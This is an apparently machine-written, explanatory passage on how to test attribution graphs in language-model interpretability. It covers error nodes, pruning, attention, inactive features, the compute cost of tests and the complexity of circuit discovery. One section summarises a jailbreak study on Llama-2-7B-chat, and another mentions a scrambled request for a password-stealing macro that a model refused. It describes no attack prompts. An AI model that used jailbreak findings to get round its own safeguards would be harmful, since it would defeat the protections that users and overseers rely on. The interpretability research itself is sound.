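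On FLUX.1 [schnell], the features from the graph gave the requested colour in 82% of images. Features that tend to be active at the same time as the red feature gave it in 77%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The graph's features destroyed the object less often, in 14% of images compared with 22%. The graph had a larger advantage on the other two models, where a vision-language model judged the images. Choosing features with the graph therefore improves on using activation statistics alone, but on FLUX.1 [schnell] those statistics gave most of the benefit.

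### Editing a fact as an outside check

Ameisen et al. and Mazur et al. tested graphs from their own methods. A survey from September 2026 found no standalone audit of how faithful attribution graphs are. But an experiment from the same month provides a useful outside check, because the researchers changed a model in a known way and looked at the effect on its graphs.

In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) edited single facts in the weights of Gemma 2 2B. One edit made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They built a graph before and after each edit, using the same CLT both times, and looked for features that had appeared or disappeared. If the graphs are accurate, the differences should concern the edited fact.

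Across 20 edits, the CLT's replacement score fell by a median of about 0.3 on prompts about the changed fact, including rephrased ones. It hardly changed on prompts about other subjects with the same kind of fact. More of the computation had moved into the error nodes, but only on prompts where the edit applied. Training the CLT further on general text from the edited model did not restore the score.

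The replacement score fell where the model had changed and stayed steady elsewhere, which counts in its favour. The completeness score fell by only about 0.06, so someone who relied on it could have missed the problem. A CLT trained on one version of a model can therefore be unreliable for a later version exactly where the two differ. But the check can't detect a shortcut like the one in the tiny network, because a shortcut with perfect reconstruction leaves nothing in the error nodes.

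Editing a fact also changed most of the graph, with an average of 94% of the feature nodes in the edited graph counting as new over 500 edits. To separate the edit's effect from background changes, Friedman and Song measured how much activations changed on prompts about unedited facts, and kept only features whose change was larger than 99% of those changes. This left 14% of the nodes that had gained activation and 3% of those that had lost it. Comparing two graphs without such a baseline could make almost any feature look relevant.

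Finally, they steered the selected features in the unedited model to see whether this could reproduce the edit. Over 24 edits, they compared the selected features with equally large groups chosen for the highest influence on the same answer, for the highest activation, or at random. The figures below show the change in the answer's logit relative to the average logit, using the top 5% of features before the filter for background changes.

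| Aim | Features that changed with the edit | Features with the most influence |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the new answer | +10.0 | +5.9 |
| Lower the old answer | −42.4 | −41.3 |

Both methods did much better than ranking by activation or choosing at random. The ordinary influence ranking lowered the old answer as well as the comparison of two graphs did, and after the filter it did better (−35.3 against −24.8). This supports the result of Ameisen and colleagues' first test, using a different model, a different CLT and prompts from an existing dataset of facts.

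Friedman and Song report each group at its own best steering strength and layer range, so the effect sizes should be treated with some caution. A drop of 42 is also far more than it takes to change an answer, so the steering may have pushed the model well outside its normal range. The comparison between groups is more informative than the size of either effect, because the best setting was chosen the same way for every group.

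## Can error nodes and other unexplained computation be tested?

Researchers can test some of the unexplained computation. They can measure how much error nodes influence the output and what happens when they remove the errors. They can't yet test what the errors compute, because the graph doesn't describe that computation. Pruned nodes are easier to test, since researchers can restore them and perturb them like any other node. Inactive features are also easier to test if researchers know which ones to look for. Frozen attention patterns have no nodes, but newer methods can partly explain them.

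### Why the usual test fails on an error node

The usual perturbation test doesn't work when the later node is an error node. Because an error node has no incoming edges, the graph always predicts that the node won't change.

In the underlying model, the error almost always changes. In the earlier example, an MLP squares its input x while the transcoder multiplies it by 1.5, so the error is x² − 1.5x. The error is 1 at an input of 2 and 4.5 at an input of 3, but the graph predicts 1 in both cases. A researcher can measure the new error by running the transcoder on the perturbed model's MLP inputs and subtracting its estimates from the real MLP outputs. But finding a change would only confirm that the error isn't constant, which is already known.

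The same measurement could help fill in the missing edges. At an input of 2, the error rises by 2.5 for each unit of input, so an edge based on this slope would predict an error of 3.5 at an input of 3, much closer to the actual error of 4.5 than the graph's prediction of 1. Such an edge would show which earlier features drive the error, but not what the error represents. It would also become less accurate as the perturbation grew.

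An error node's outgoing edges are easier to test, because the researcher can subtract the error from the MLP output and see how later features respond. As with ordinary features, constrained patching almost guarantees the direct effects, so only the knock-on effects are informative.

Features also have labels, which allow further tests. A "Texas" feature, for example, should be active on other texts about Texas, and swapping it for a "California" feature should change the capital the model names. An error node has no label, so there is no reason to expect any particular result from doubling it. Error vectors differ from prompt to prompt, so there are no other examples of the same error to compare it with. One error may also combine several unrelated signals, which a test of the whole node can't separate.

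### How much influence comes from errors?

The completeness score of 0.80 and replacement score of 0.61 from the first section belong to a single prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", so they aren't typical values for the method. Ameisen and colleagues also built a graph for this prompt with per-layer transcoders:

| Transcoders (10 million features) | Completeness score | Replacement score | Influence that starts at errors |
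|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 | 39% |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 | 63% |

The two graphs have almost the same completeness score, but errors account for far more of the influence in the second. Path length probably explains most of the difference. Suppose each step back from the output has the same chance of avoiding an error. The replacement score then falls to 0.61 after about 2.2 steps if that chance is 0.80, and to 0.37 after four steps if it is 0.78. These lengths are close to the average path lengths of 2.3 and 3.7 for the two kinds of transcoder on the Copenhagen prompt. This rough calculation combines two prompts, but it suggests that errors are more likely to hide the start of a long chain of steps than a short one, even if the transcoder is equally accurate at each step.

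Ameisen and colleagues also averaged the scores over 260 prompts taken from ordinary text. Switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved the scores most. Adding features also helped, but with diminishing returns, so getting rid of errors by training ever larger transcoders takes a lot of compute.

The reconstruction error is about 11.5% for the largest CLT for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for the largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku. These figures are lower than the 39% of influence that starts at errors in the table, but they are computed from squared distances. An error vector with 11.5% of the squared length of the MLP output has about 34% of the output's length, and one with 21.7% has about 47%. Errors also add up over several steps of a path, whereas the reconstruction error is measured one layer at a time and then averaged.

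### Pruning adds to the unexplained part

Both scores can count pruned nodes as errors, so a smaller graph explains less of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for "The International Advanced Security Group (IA" at four thresholds:

| Share of node influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 | 13% |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 | 17% |
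| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 | 30% |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 | 42% |

Removing the first nodes lowers the completeness score only a little. Cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 137 lowers it by 0.04, or about 0.0004 per node. Cutting the graph from 55 nodes to 27 lowers it by 0.12, or about 0.004 per node, which is ten times as much.

At the default setting, 30% of the input to the graph's nodes is unexplained, using the completeness score's weighted average. Keeping more nodes would reduce this to 13%, so more than half of the unexplained input comes from features that the researcher chose to leave out. Those features have labels and incoming edges, and can be targets in a perturbation experiment. A low completeness score can therefore result either from the transcoder missing a lot or from the researcher pruning the graph to make it readable. Publishing the score before and after pruning would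 distinguish these two causes.

### What happens when researchers remove the errors?

Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, studied jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model give answers it would normally refuse. They used Llama-2-7B-chat, an older open model from Meta, and trained a transcoder for each layer. To see whether their graphs needed error nodes, they compared the predictions of the transcoder-based model with those of the original on ten samples:

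| Version | Mean KL divergence from the original | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| With errors | 0.0014 | 0.0009 |
| Without errors | 46.96 | 18.32 |

A KL divergence of 46.96 is very large. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would diverge from the original by at most about 10.4, the natural logarithm of 32,000, assuming the divergence is averaged over the original model's predictions, as is usual. The transcoder-based model without its error terms did much worse than that, so it must have given extremely low probabilities to tokens that the original model rated as likely.

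The errors clearly matter, but this experiment doesn't show what they do. Setting every MLP output to zero would also wreck the model without showing what any MLP computes. Removing all the errors at once takes away any information they carried about the prompt and any constant offset that later layers rely on. It also gives those layers inputs unlike any they received in training. The result would look much the same whichever of these changes caused the damage.

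The near-perfect match with the errors included isn't evidence that the graph is right either, since adding the errors back guarantees it.

The size of the effect also depends on the transcoders, which were small, with 4,096 features per layer. According to the paper's results table, the transcoder for layer 3 explains only 21% of the variance in the MLP's output, and the one for layer 5 explains 44%. (Elsewhere, the paper contradicts the table and puts the figure above 98% for every layer.) Transcoders as weak as those in the table leave much of the MLPs' output in the errors. By contrast, Anthropic's replacement for the 18-layer model matched the original's top token half the time without error correction.

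Changing one error at a time and trying several substitutes for it would be more informative. If the average error for that layer works as well as the real one, the node carries little information specific to the prompt. If an error from an unrelated prompt changes the answer but the average error doesn't, the unrelated error may just be adding misleading information. A random vector of the same length would show how much damage any disturbance of that size does. These tests could locate the important errors but wouldn't explain them.

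### Errors make other results harder to interpret

Wagle and colleagues tried 30 jailbreaks, and four succeeded. For each of the four, they compared the graph with that of a harmless prompt, found the three features whose activation had increased most, and set them to zero. This didn't restore refusal in any of the cases.

They suggest that the attacks work through many redundant features, since three features account for only about 15% of the added activation. That is plausible, but the attacks could also have worked through the errors, which the experiment left in place. Choosing features by activation may also have contributed, because activation predicts the effect of removing a feature less well than influence does. A negative result is hard to interpret when much of the computation has no features to remove.

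The errors may also have affected another result from Wagle and colleagues, who measured how much the weights of a graph's strongest paths changed between the harmless prompt and the attack. With graphs covering the first six layers, this change had a correlation of 0.46 with whether the attack succeeded. With graphs covering 16 layers, the correlation fell to 0.21, and the six-layer and 16-layer measurements were essentially unrelated across the 30 prompts. They attribute this to the poor transcoders in the added layers. With only four successful attacks, the first correlation could also have been partly luck, and we can't tell from the graphs whether it was.

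### A refusal with no visible cause

Errors can hide the part of a computation that a researcher wants to understand. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model to write an office macro that finds and steals passwords, using a prompt with many scrambled letters and randomly placed capitals. The model refused. The graph shows features related to refusal on the tokens that open the assistant's turn, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so researchers cannot trace how the model recognized the request as harmful.

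A researcher could still suppress the refusal features and check whether the model complies, which would test the last step. They could also remove the error nodes on each scrambled word in turn to see which ones the refusal features depend on. That might show which words revealed the request, but not how the model processed them.

Another option is to build a graph for the same request with normal spelling. The transcoder would reconstruct it better, and features for passwords or malware might appear. The researcher could then add those features to the scrambled prompt, with its error nodes removed, and check whether the refusal returns. A returning refusal would show that such features are enough to cause one, but the model might still have recognized the scrambled request in some other way.

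Ameisen and colleagues aren't surprised by the errors here, because the prompt is very different from the text they trained the CLT on. This is a serious limitation for safety work, since people trying to get round a model's safeguards have good reason to write unusual prompts.

### What might the errors contain?

Ameisen and colleagues call the unexplained part of the computation "dark matter". They attribute it partly to transcoders being too small to have a feature for every concept the model represents. If this were the only cause, a large enough transcoder would replace all the errors with features.

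But the transcoder can also fail to detect a concept that it has a feature for. Models often represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two rarely active features that share one dimension. A decoder with a simple threshold can recover both almost perfectly as they become rarer, but any purely linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. An error can therefore come from how the transcoder detects features, and adding more features wouldn't necessarily remove it.

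Earlier work on this question used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which reconstruct a vector of activations from a few features instead of imitating an MLP. *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological* (Gurnee, 2024) found that replacing a vector with an SAE's reconstruction changed the model's predictions much more than moving the vector the same distance in a random direction. SAE errors therefore tend to lie in directions that matter more to the model than random ones do.

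Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict SAE errors from the original activations. A linear map could predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of the variation in its length. Larger SAEs mostly made large errors on the same passages as smaller ones. So the errors are quite regular, but these results don't show what the model uses them for.

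A 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, *What is the functional role of SAE errors?*, came closer to testing this. It studied how a Gemma 2 model makes a verb agree with its subject when a clause separates them. Removing the SAE errors destroyed the model's performance, but restoring a small group of features in later layers to their original values brought it back. The post suggests that the errors may hold intermediate results that the model builds up over several layers.

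This is a promising way to study errors because it describes them by the labelled features that depend on them. But if the restored features already represent the answer, such as "the verb is plural", restoring them would repair the output whatever the errors contributed. Stronger evidence would be that the errors affect these features and few others, and that an error taken from a sentence with a plural subject pushes them towards the plural.

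Researchers could also train a second dictionary of features on the errors themselves. Features with sensible labels would be encouraging but not enough. Shi and colleagues cite 2026 work in which SAEs whose directions had hardly moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. They rank claims about features by strength, from the claim that the model represents some property to an explanation of what the model computes. The stronger claims need an intervention and a measured change in behaviour. Most of the evidence on error nodes so far supports only much weaker claims.

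### Can a graph warn of mistakes without explaining them?

Researchers may be able to use a graph to detect when a model is making a mistake, even without knowing what the nodes mean. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct solve problems step by step and built a graph for each step. They summarized each graph with statistics such as the number of active features, their activations and influence, and how densely they were connected. They then trained a classifier to predict from these statistics whether the step was correct.

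| Task | Incorrect steps | Classifier's score | Best rival method's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 92.5 | 76.5 |
| True/false logic | 0.2% | 75.9 | 58.8 |
| School word problems | 6.6% | 70.2 | 62.6 |

The score is the percentage chance that the classifier rates a randomly chosen incorrect step as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing would give 50. The methods it was compared with used the model's output probabilities or internal activations.

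Such a classifier could reasonably include the share of influence that comes from error nodes, since unusually large errors might mean that the model is handling a problem in a way the transcoder rarely saw in training. This would give error nodes a practical use and would be easy to test, because each step has a known right answer.

But a classifier that works on one task may not work on another. The one that Zhao and colleagues trained on arithmetic scored 57.0 on word problems, and the one trained on word problems scored 45.8 on logic, which is worse than guessing. Even on arithmetic, the arithmetic classifier has to flag 37% of the correct steps to catch 95% of the incorrect ones. Because only 1.2% of the steps are incorrect, only about 3% of the flagged steps would contain a mistake.

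Zhao and colleagues could sometimes trace a classifier's warning to a cause. In one problem, the model multiplied before it had finished the sum in the brackets. The classifier flagged the step, and the graph contained a very active feature related to multiplication. When they set this feature to zero, the model did the steps in order and got the right answer. This worked because the feature had a recognizable meaning. If the same warning had come from an error node, they could have removed the error, but they would have had no hypothesis about why that should help.

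### Attention patterns have no nodes

Error nodes at least show where something is missing. A graph treats attention patterns as given, so it doesn't show where the missing computation is in attention. Ameisen and colleagues say that this makes their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases.

For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has edges from features for the earlier "Sally" to features for saying "Sally" and to the output, but it doesn't show why the model attended to that word. Researchers already understand the likely mechanism from work on much smaller models. Attention heads called induction heads attend to the word that followed an earlier copy of the current word, so at the second "Aunt" they attend to "Sally".

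A standard perturbation test wouldn't reveal the gap. Suppressing the "Sally" features should make "Sally" less likely, as the graph predicts, and constrained patching keeps the attention patterns fixed. The graph could have a high completeness score and pass this test while leaving out the most interesting step.

Multiple-choice questions have the same problem. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model what year the Second World War ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph attributes the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", which doesn't explain how the model identified 1945 as correct. They searched manually and found three features that seem to be active on the correct option of such questions, and interventions showed that these play a crucial role. They suspect that the features draw the model's attention to the correct option. But the model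 might instead label "B" and "1945" as belonging together and use that label to attend directly to the letter.

Researchers can measure how much an effect depends on attention by running the same perturbation twice, once with attention patterns fixed and once with them allowed to change. In the "Aunt Sally" example, they could suppress the features for the first "Aunt". If "Sally" became much less likely only when attention could change, the first "Aunt" must matter mainly because it helps the model find "Sally". This comparison requires no new nodes, but it shows only the combined effect of all attention changes.

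To explain a pattern, researchers need to break down the score that an attention head gives to each earlier position:

score(i, j) = x(i)ᵀ M x(j)

Here x(i) is the vector at the current position, x(j) is the vector at the earlier one, and M is a fixed matrix for that head. If each vector is a sum of contributions from features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, one from each position. In the "Aunt Sally" example, an important pair might be "this word is Aunt" at the end of the prompt and "the previous word is Aunt" at "Sally". With 100 features at each position, there are 10,000 feature pairs for one head and one pair of positions.

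In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) added this kind of breakdown to attribution graphs and applied it to examples including induction and multiple-choice questions. The breakdown gives researchers testable claims about a frozen attention pattern. For example, if a pair of features raises the score for "Sally", suppressing either feature while attention is free to change should reduce the attention that "Sally" receives.

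The breakdown is incomplete. The head converts its scores into weights that add up to 1, so the weight on "Sally" also depends on the scores of all the other words. Adding the same amount to every score would not change the weights. Several heads may also contribute to the same behavior, and then the explanation for one head can be misleading.

Reconstruction errors also matter more here than in the rest of the graph, because the score is a product of two vectors. If features account for 80% of the relevant part of each vector, pairs of features account for only 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, of the score. The other 36% comes from terms that involve at least one error.

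The missing attention seems to affect even the simpler graphs. In the "DAG" example, the word "National" has almost no influence on the output, although the model has to take into account that the "N" in the brackets already stands for it. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" matters mainly through its effect on attention patterns. A word with an influence score close to zero may therefore still matter.

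### Inactive features

A graph includes only active features, but a model's answer can also depend on a feature being inactive. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for "can't answer" are suppressed when the model recognizes a name or has learned the answer to a question. To understand why the model invents facts about a person, a researcher needs to know why these features were inactive, but the graph omits them by default.

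Suppose a "can't answer" feature has a threshold of 2. It receives an input of 5 from features that are active on most questions and −4 from a feature for famous names. The total is 1, so the feature is inactive and doesn't appear in the graph. If a researcher suppresses the famous-name feature, the total rises to 5, the "can't answer" feature becomes active, and the model may decline to answer.

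Unlike an error node, an inactive feature can have a label, and the transcoder's weights determine what would activate it. A researcher who suspects a particular inactive feature can add it to the graph and test it like any other, but it is hard to find the right one among tens of millions. Ameisen and colleagues found such features by comparing two similar prompts, one about Michael Jordan and one about an invented "Michael Batkin", and looking at features that were active on at least one of them. This works well if the researcher already knows which contrast matters, but it gives up one of the main advantages of attribution graphs, their ability to reveal mechanisms nobody had thought of.

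Looking at connections across many prompts doesn't solve the problem. Many pairs of features have strong connections in the transcoder's weights but never affect each other in practice, because millions of features share the same residual stream. Ameisen and colleagues filter these connections out by giving more weight to pairs that are often active together. But if one feature always suppresses another, the two are never active together, so the filter also removes the connection that keeps the second feature inactive.

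They suggest searching more systematically by removing each active feature in turn and recording which inactive ones become active. This would find the "can't answer" feature in the example above. But if two features for famous names each contributed −4, removing either one would raise the total input only from −3 to 1, still below the threshold. The researcher would have to remove both at once to find the "can't answer" feature.

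## How does the cost of testing grow with the size of the graph?

Removing each feature in an attribution graph once takes about as much computation as building the graph, and as the graph gets larger, the computation for both grows at the same rate. The computation needed to remove features in combination grows much faster, because doubling the number of features gives about four times as many pairs and eight times as many triples.

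### A worked example

The figures in this example are calculated, not measured. A model with 2 billion parameters processes a 20-token prompt, with 100 active features per token. The graph has 2,000 feature nodes before pruning, so building it takes about 2,000 backward passes.

A forward pass takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, or 8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP for this prompt. A backward pass should take no more than that, because it skips the MLPs and doesn't compute gradients for the weights.

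A backward pass from one feature gives the direct effects of all earlier features on it. A forward pass with one feature removed gives that feature's total effect on each later feature and on the output. For a graph of 2,000 features, 2,000 passes of either kind cover all of the pairs in which one feature can affect the other. There are about a million such pairs, because the source must be in an earlier layer than its target and no later in the prompt.

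Combinations need a separate forward pass each:

| Features removed together | Forward passes | FLOP | Time on one H100 | Share of transcoder training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2,000 | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ | 0.3 seconds | less than a millionth |
| Two | 2 million | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ | 5 minutes | 0.04% |
| Three | 1.3 billion | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | 59 hours | 28% |
| Four | 660 billion | 5.3 × 10²² | 29,000 hours | 140 times |

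The last two columns use the estimate of 210 H100-hours for training a CLT on Gemma 2 2B and assume the same chip speed. Real runs would take longer, because a 20-token prompt leaves most of a GPU idle unless the program runs many copies at once.

Pruning greatly reduces the computation needed to test combinations of features. If it leaves 200 of the 2,000 features, there are 19,900 pairs and 1.3 million triples, and testing all the triples takes less computation than testing all the pairs in the full graph. However, these tests can't reveal a mistake about a feature that pruning removed.

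Grouping features into supernodes has an even larger effect. Twelve supernodes have 4,095 combinations of any size, so testing all of them takes only about twice as many passes as removing the 2,000 features one by one. Researchers can therefore get a complete answer about whether several mechanisms can replace one another at the level of supernodes, as long as the groups are right.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

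The table assumes one layer range and one steering factor per test. Trying ten ranges and five factors would multiply every row by 50. Removing each feature once would still take only 100,000 passes, but testing the triples would take 14 times as much compute as training the transcoder.

A program can reduce the computation by starting each run at the layer where the first change occurs, because the earlier layers give the same results as in the original run. If features are spread evenly over the layers, this roughly halves the computation for single removals. The reduction is smaller for combinations, because the run has to start at the earliest removed feature.

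Reading the results of a test can take more compute than producing them. Measuring the 2,000 features already in the graph adds almost no compute, but finding which inactive features have become active requires running the transcoder's whole encoder at every token. With 2 million features and a residual stream of 2,304 numbers, as in Gemma 2 2B, this takes about 1.8 × 10¹¹ FLOP per test, more than twice as much as the forward pass.

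Ameisen and colleagues scored graphs for 260 prompts, a number they say they chose because generating graphs takes a lot of computation. They removed every feature on only 20 prompts and don't explain the smaller number. One of their two removal tests also covered several layer ranges, which may have made it take more computation.

Repeated evaluation can take more compute than training. Shi and colleagues collect published compute figures, including those for Chanin's 2026 audit of a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, which used roughly 500 to 650 H100-hours for evaluation and about 84 for training the dictionaries. That audit didn't involve attribution graphs, but it shows how quickly compute use rises when researchers repeat a set of tests across many dictionaries and random seeds.

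The largest omission is human time. Removing 2,000 features one at a time gives about a million effects on later features. A program can quickly compare these with the graph's influence scores, but a person usually has to find out why a prediction failed. If 1% of the effects looked suspicious and each took one minute to examine, the work would take about 167 hours.

An exhaustive search also leaves out some of the most informative experiments. In the Dallas example, testing every combination of removals would not have included swapping "Texas" for "California", because the California features weren't in the graph. Someone had to think of the swap, find those features with a second prompt, and decide in advance what answer would count as a success.

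### Longer prompts, larger models and larger dictionaries

A graph can grow because the prompt is longer, because the model is larger, or because the transcoder has more features. The table shows what happens when each of these doubles, assuming that the number of active features per layer and token stays the same:

| Change | Active features | Possible edges | Error nodes | Cost of removing each feature once | Cost of removing all pairs |
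|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as many tokens | × 2 | × 4 | × 2 | × 4 | × 8 |
| Twice as many layers | × 2 | × 4 | × 2 | × 4 | × 8 |
| Twice as many features in the dictionary | no change | no change | no change | no change | no change |

Doubling the length of a prompt quadruples the compute needed both to build the graph and to run the single-feature tests, so the ratio between the two hardly changes. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, removing each of the 100,000 feature nodes once would take about 13 minutes of H100 time by the arithmetic above. Removing every pair of them would take more than 50 times as much compute as training the transcoder.

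Explaining attention patterns would add more to test. A prompt of 20 tokens has 210 pairs of positions between which a head can move information, counting each position paired with itself. Each pair of positions can have up to 10,000 feature pairs, so a single attention head has up to 2.1 million terms to explain. That number grows with the square of the prompt's length and the square of the number of active features at each position.

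The number of error nodes depends only on the number of layers and tokens, so a model with more layers has more of them for the same prompt. A 20-token prompt gives 520 error nodes in Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, and 840 in Gemma 2 9B, which has 42. Removing each error node once therefore adds hundreds of passes to the 2,000 needed for features.

The compute needed for a forward pass grows in proportion to the number of parameters, but the compute needed to train a CLT grows faster. A 9B model needs 4.5 times as much compute per pass as a 2B model, but an estimated 18 times as much to train its CLT. If the 9B model also had 100 active features per token, testing all triples would take about 7% as much compute as training the CLT, compared with 28% for the 2B model. With 235 active features per token, as in the largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, it would take about 90% as much. The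 compute needed for joint tests is much more sensitive to the number of active features than to the size of the model.

A larger dictionary doesn't have to produce a larger graph, because the number of active features depends mainly on the sparsity penalty. On the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues kept the penalty constant, and the number of active features stayed roughly the same as the dictionary grew. On Haiku, the number would have risen, so they increased the penalty. They generally aimed for active features in the low hundreds because this gave graphs they could interpret. Researchers therefore partly choose a graph's size, and so the number of tests it needs, based on how much people can read.

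The length of training also affects the size of the graphs. In Draye and colleagues' Llama-3.2-1B run, the average number of active features fell below 100 a third of the way through training and kept falling. Stopping early would have saved training compute but produced larger graphs, each of which would have taken more work to build and test.

A larger dictionary adds inactive features. With 10 million features instead of 2 million, checking which ones a removal has activated would take about 12 times as much computation as the forward pass. Adding features can make the errors smaller, but the 20-token prompt will still have 520 error nodes unless the transcoder becomes perfect.

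### Does the unexplained part shrink with scale?

Within a single model, larger dictionaries leave smaller errors. When Ameisen and colleagues enlarged the dictionary for the 18-layer model, the reconstruction error fell while the number of active features stayed roughly constant. For Haiku, both fell. The larger dictionaries were also trained for longer, which may explain some of the improvement.

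Comparing the largest transcoders for the two models seems to point the other way:

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Active features per token | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |
| Training tokens | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |
| Training data | pretraining text only | pretraining and fine-tuning data |
| Sparsity penalty | the same for every dictionary size | higher for larger dictionaries |

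Haiku's transcoder has three times as many features as the smaller model's and uses more than twice as many per token, but leaves nearly twice as much unexplained. This single comparison doesn't establish that larger models are harder to explain, because nearly everything about the two models differs. Haiku may represent so many more concepts that 30 million features cover them less well than 10 million cover the smaller model's. Differences in training data or in the sparsity penalty may also contribute.

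To measure a trend, researchers would have to train transcoders for several models from one family, using the same data, a fixed rule for dictionary size, and a similar number of active features per layer. Results from other models make a simple trend with model size look doubtful. The transcoders that Draye and colleagues trained for two small models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, explain about 70% to 80% of the variance in the MLP outputs. This leaves 20% to 30% unexplained, at least about as much as for Haiku.

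Their graphs still have a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.95, well above the 0.61 and 0.80 for the 18-layer model's "telephone" graph. The prompts may explain part of the difference, since one of their examples, 'The opposite of "large" is', is much simpler than a phrase from a patent document. Lower reconstruction error on one model than on another therefore doesn't guarantee more complete graphs.

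Better evidence on dictionary size comes from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Shi and colleagues report a formula that Engels and colleagues fitted to SAEs of different sizes for one layer of Gemma 2 9B:

unexplained variance = 0.186 + 2.708 × d^(−0.317)

Here d is the number of features in the dictionary. The formula gives an unexplained share of 31% for 16,384 features, 25% for 131,072 and 22% for about a million. Only the second term shrinks as the dictionary grows, and halving it takes about nine times as many features. If the formula held for all sizes, the unexplained share would never fall below 18.6%.

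That floor is an extrapolation. Shi and colleagues stress that nobody has proved it unavoidable, and a different method might get below it. It also comes from SAEs at a single layer, so we can't infer from it how much a CLT would leave unexplained. But it is a reason to doubt that adding features will eventually remove all the errors.

The makeup of the reconstruction error also changes as dictionaries grow. Engels and colleagues split the error into a part that a linear map could predict from the original activations and a remainder. With the number of active features held constant, the predictable part shrank in larger dictionaries, while the remainder stayed roughly the same. One possible reason is that some of the activation has no sparse structure for a dictionary to learn. When Gao and colleagues tested random data, error hardly fell as dictionary size increased. The scaling exponent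 was about −0.04, compared with −0.26 on activations from GPT-2 small.

Smaller errors may not make the tests more successful either, since larger CLTs did no better at predicting the effects of perturbations on the 18-layer model.

### Could a better search avoid testing every combination?

Most of the combinations in the worked example are probably uninteresting, so a good method might find the important ones without trying them all. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies how far this is possible by analysing how the time needed to answer questions about a network's circuits (the sets of neurons behind some behaviour) grows with the network's size.

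Many of these questions turned out to be NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed answer to such a problem, but every known method of finding one can take a time that grows exponentially with the problem's size. Here are some of the results for multi-layer perceptrons:

| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Which neurons are active on one set of inputs but not on another? | Fast |
| Can removing some set of at most k neurons change the output for this input? | NP-complete |
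| Can some set of at most k neurons produce the output for this input on its own? | NP-complete |
| Can some set of at most k neurons do so for every possible input? | Harder still |
| Does the output survive the removal of any k neurons from a chosen group? | Hard in general, but manageable for small groups |
| Which set of neurons produces the output and contains at least one that it can't lose? | Fast |

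The NP-complete problems are hard because of the search. One forward pass can confirm that removing three proposed neurons changes the output, but showing that no such three exist may require ruling out every possible set of three. Adolfi and colleagues show that the problems remain hard even for networks with few layers, and that accepting a set close to the smallest possible size doesn't make them easy.

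Some of these problems have better methods than trying every set. An NP-complete question can be translated into Boolean satisfiability, a logic problem whose solvers programmers have improved for decades. These solvers often work well in practice, although they can still take exponential time. An efficient translation of this kind is unlikely to exist for a circuit that has to work on every possible input, because even checking a proposed answer is hard.

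That gap helps explain why a circuit can pass every test on a chosen dataset and then fail elsewhere. An attribution graph describes one prompt, so testing it on that prompt is the easier problem. Showing that the same mechanism produces the answer on all similar prompts is much harder.

The result for small groups supports testing combinations of supernodes. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of units the researcher chooses to remove, but it doesn't depend on the size of the network. Twelve units give about 4,000 combinations, 20 give about a million, and 30 give about a billion. Testing every combination of a dozen supernodes is therefore feasible even in a large model, because the model's size affects only the compute needed for each pass.

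The last row of the table describes a circuit that Adolfi and colleagues call quasi-minimal. Suppose a researcher lists 2,000 features and removes them from the top down. The output is correct with none removed and wrong with all removed, so at some point removing one more feature must change it from correct to wrong. To find such a feature, the researcher can start by removing the first 1,000. If the output is still correct, one such feature is further down the list, and if the output is wrong, one is among the first 1,000. Halving the remaining range each time finds one in about 11 tests.

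This takes very little compute, but it shows only that the remaining features are enough to produce the output and that at least one of them is necessary in that set. Hundreds of the other remaining features may do nothing, and a different order in the list could lead to a different necessary feature.

### Which of these results apply to attribution graphs?

The hardness results are about the worst case. They show that the search is very slow on some networks, but a trained network might have a structure that makes it easier. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think the evidence so far counts against it.

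The theorems also concern neurons, whereas the nodes of an attribution graph are transcoder features. Transformers contain MLPs, so the results are relevant to searches for circuits among a transformer's neurons. The local replacement model resembles an MLP because it is a large feed-forward network whose units are features with thresholds. Finding the smallest set of features that produces an output is therefore probably hard too, but the theorems don't prove this.

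Building an attribution graph and pruning it by influence avoid these problems, because neither requires searching through sets of features. But neither step guarantees that the remaining features are enough to produce the output, or that no smaller set would be enough.

The methods for small groups and quasi-minimal circuits carry over more directly because they only require running the model with chosen features removed, which constrained patching allows. The 11-step search would work on any list of features in a graph if removing all of them changes the output.

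### When is it enough to remove one feature at a time?

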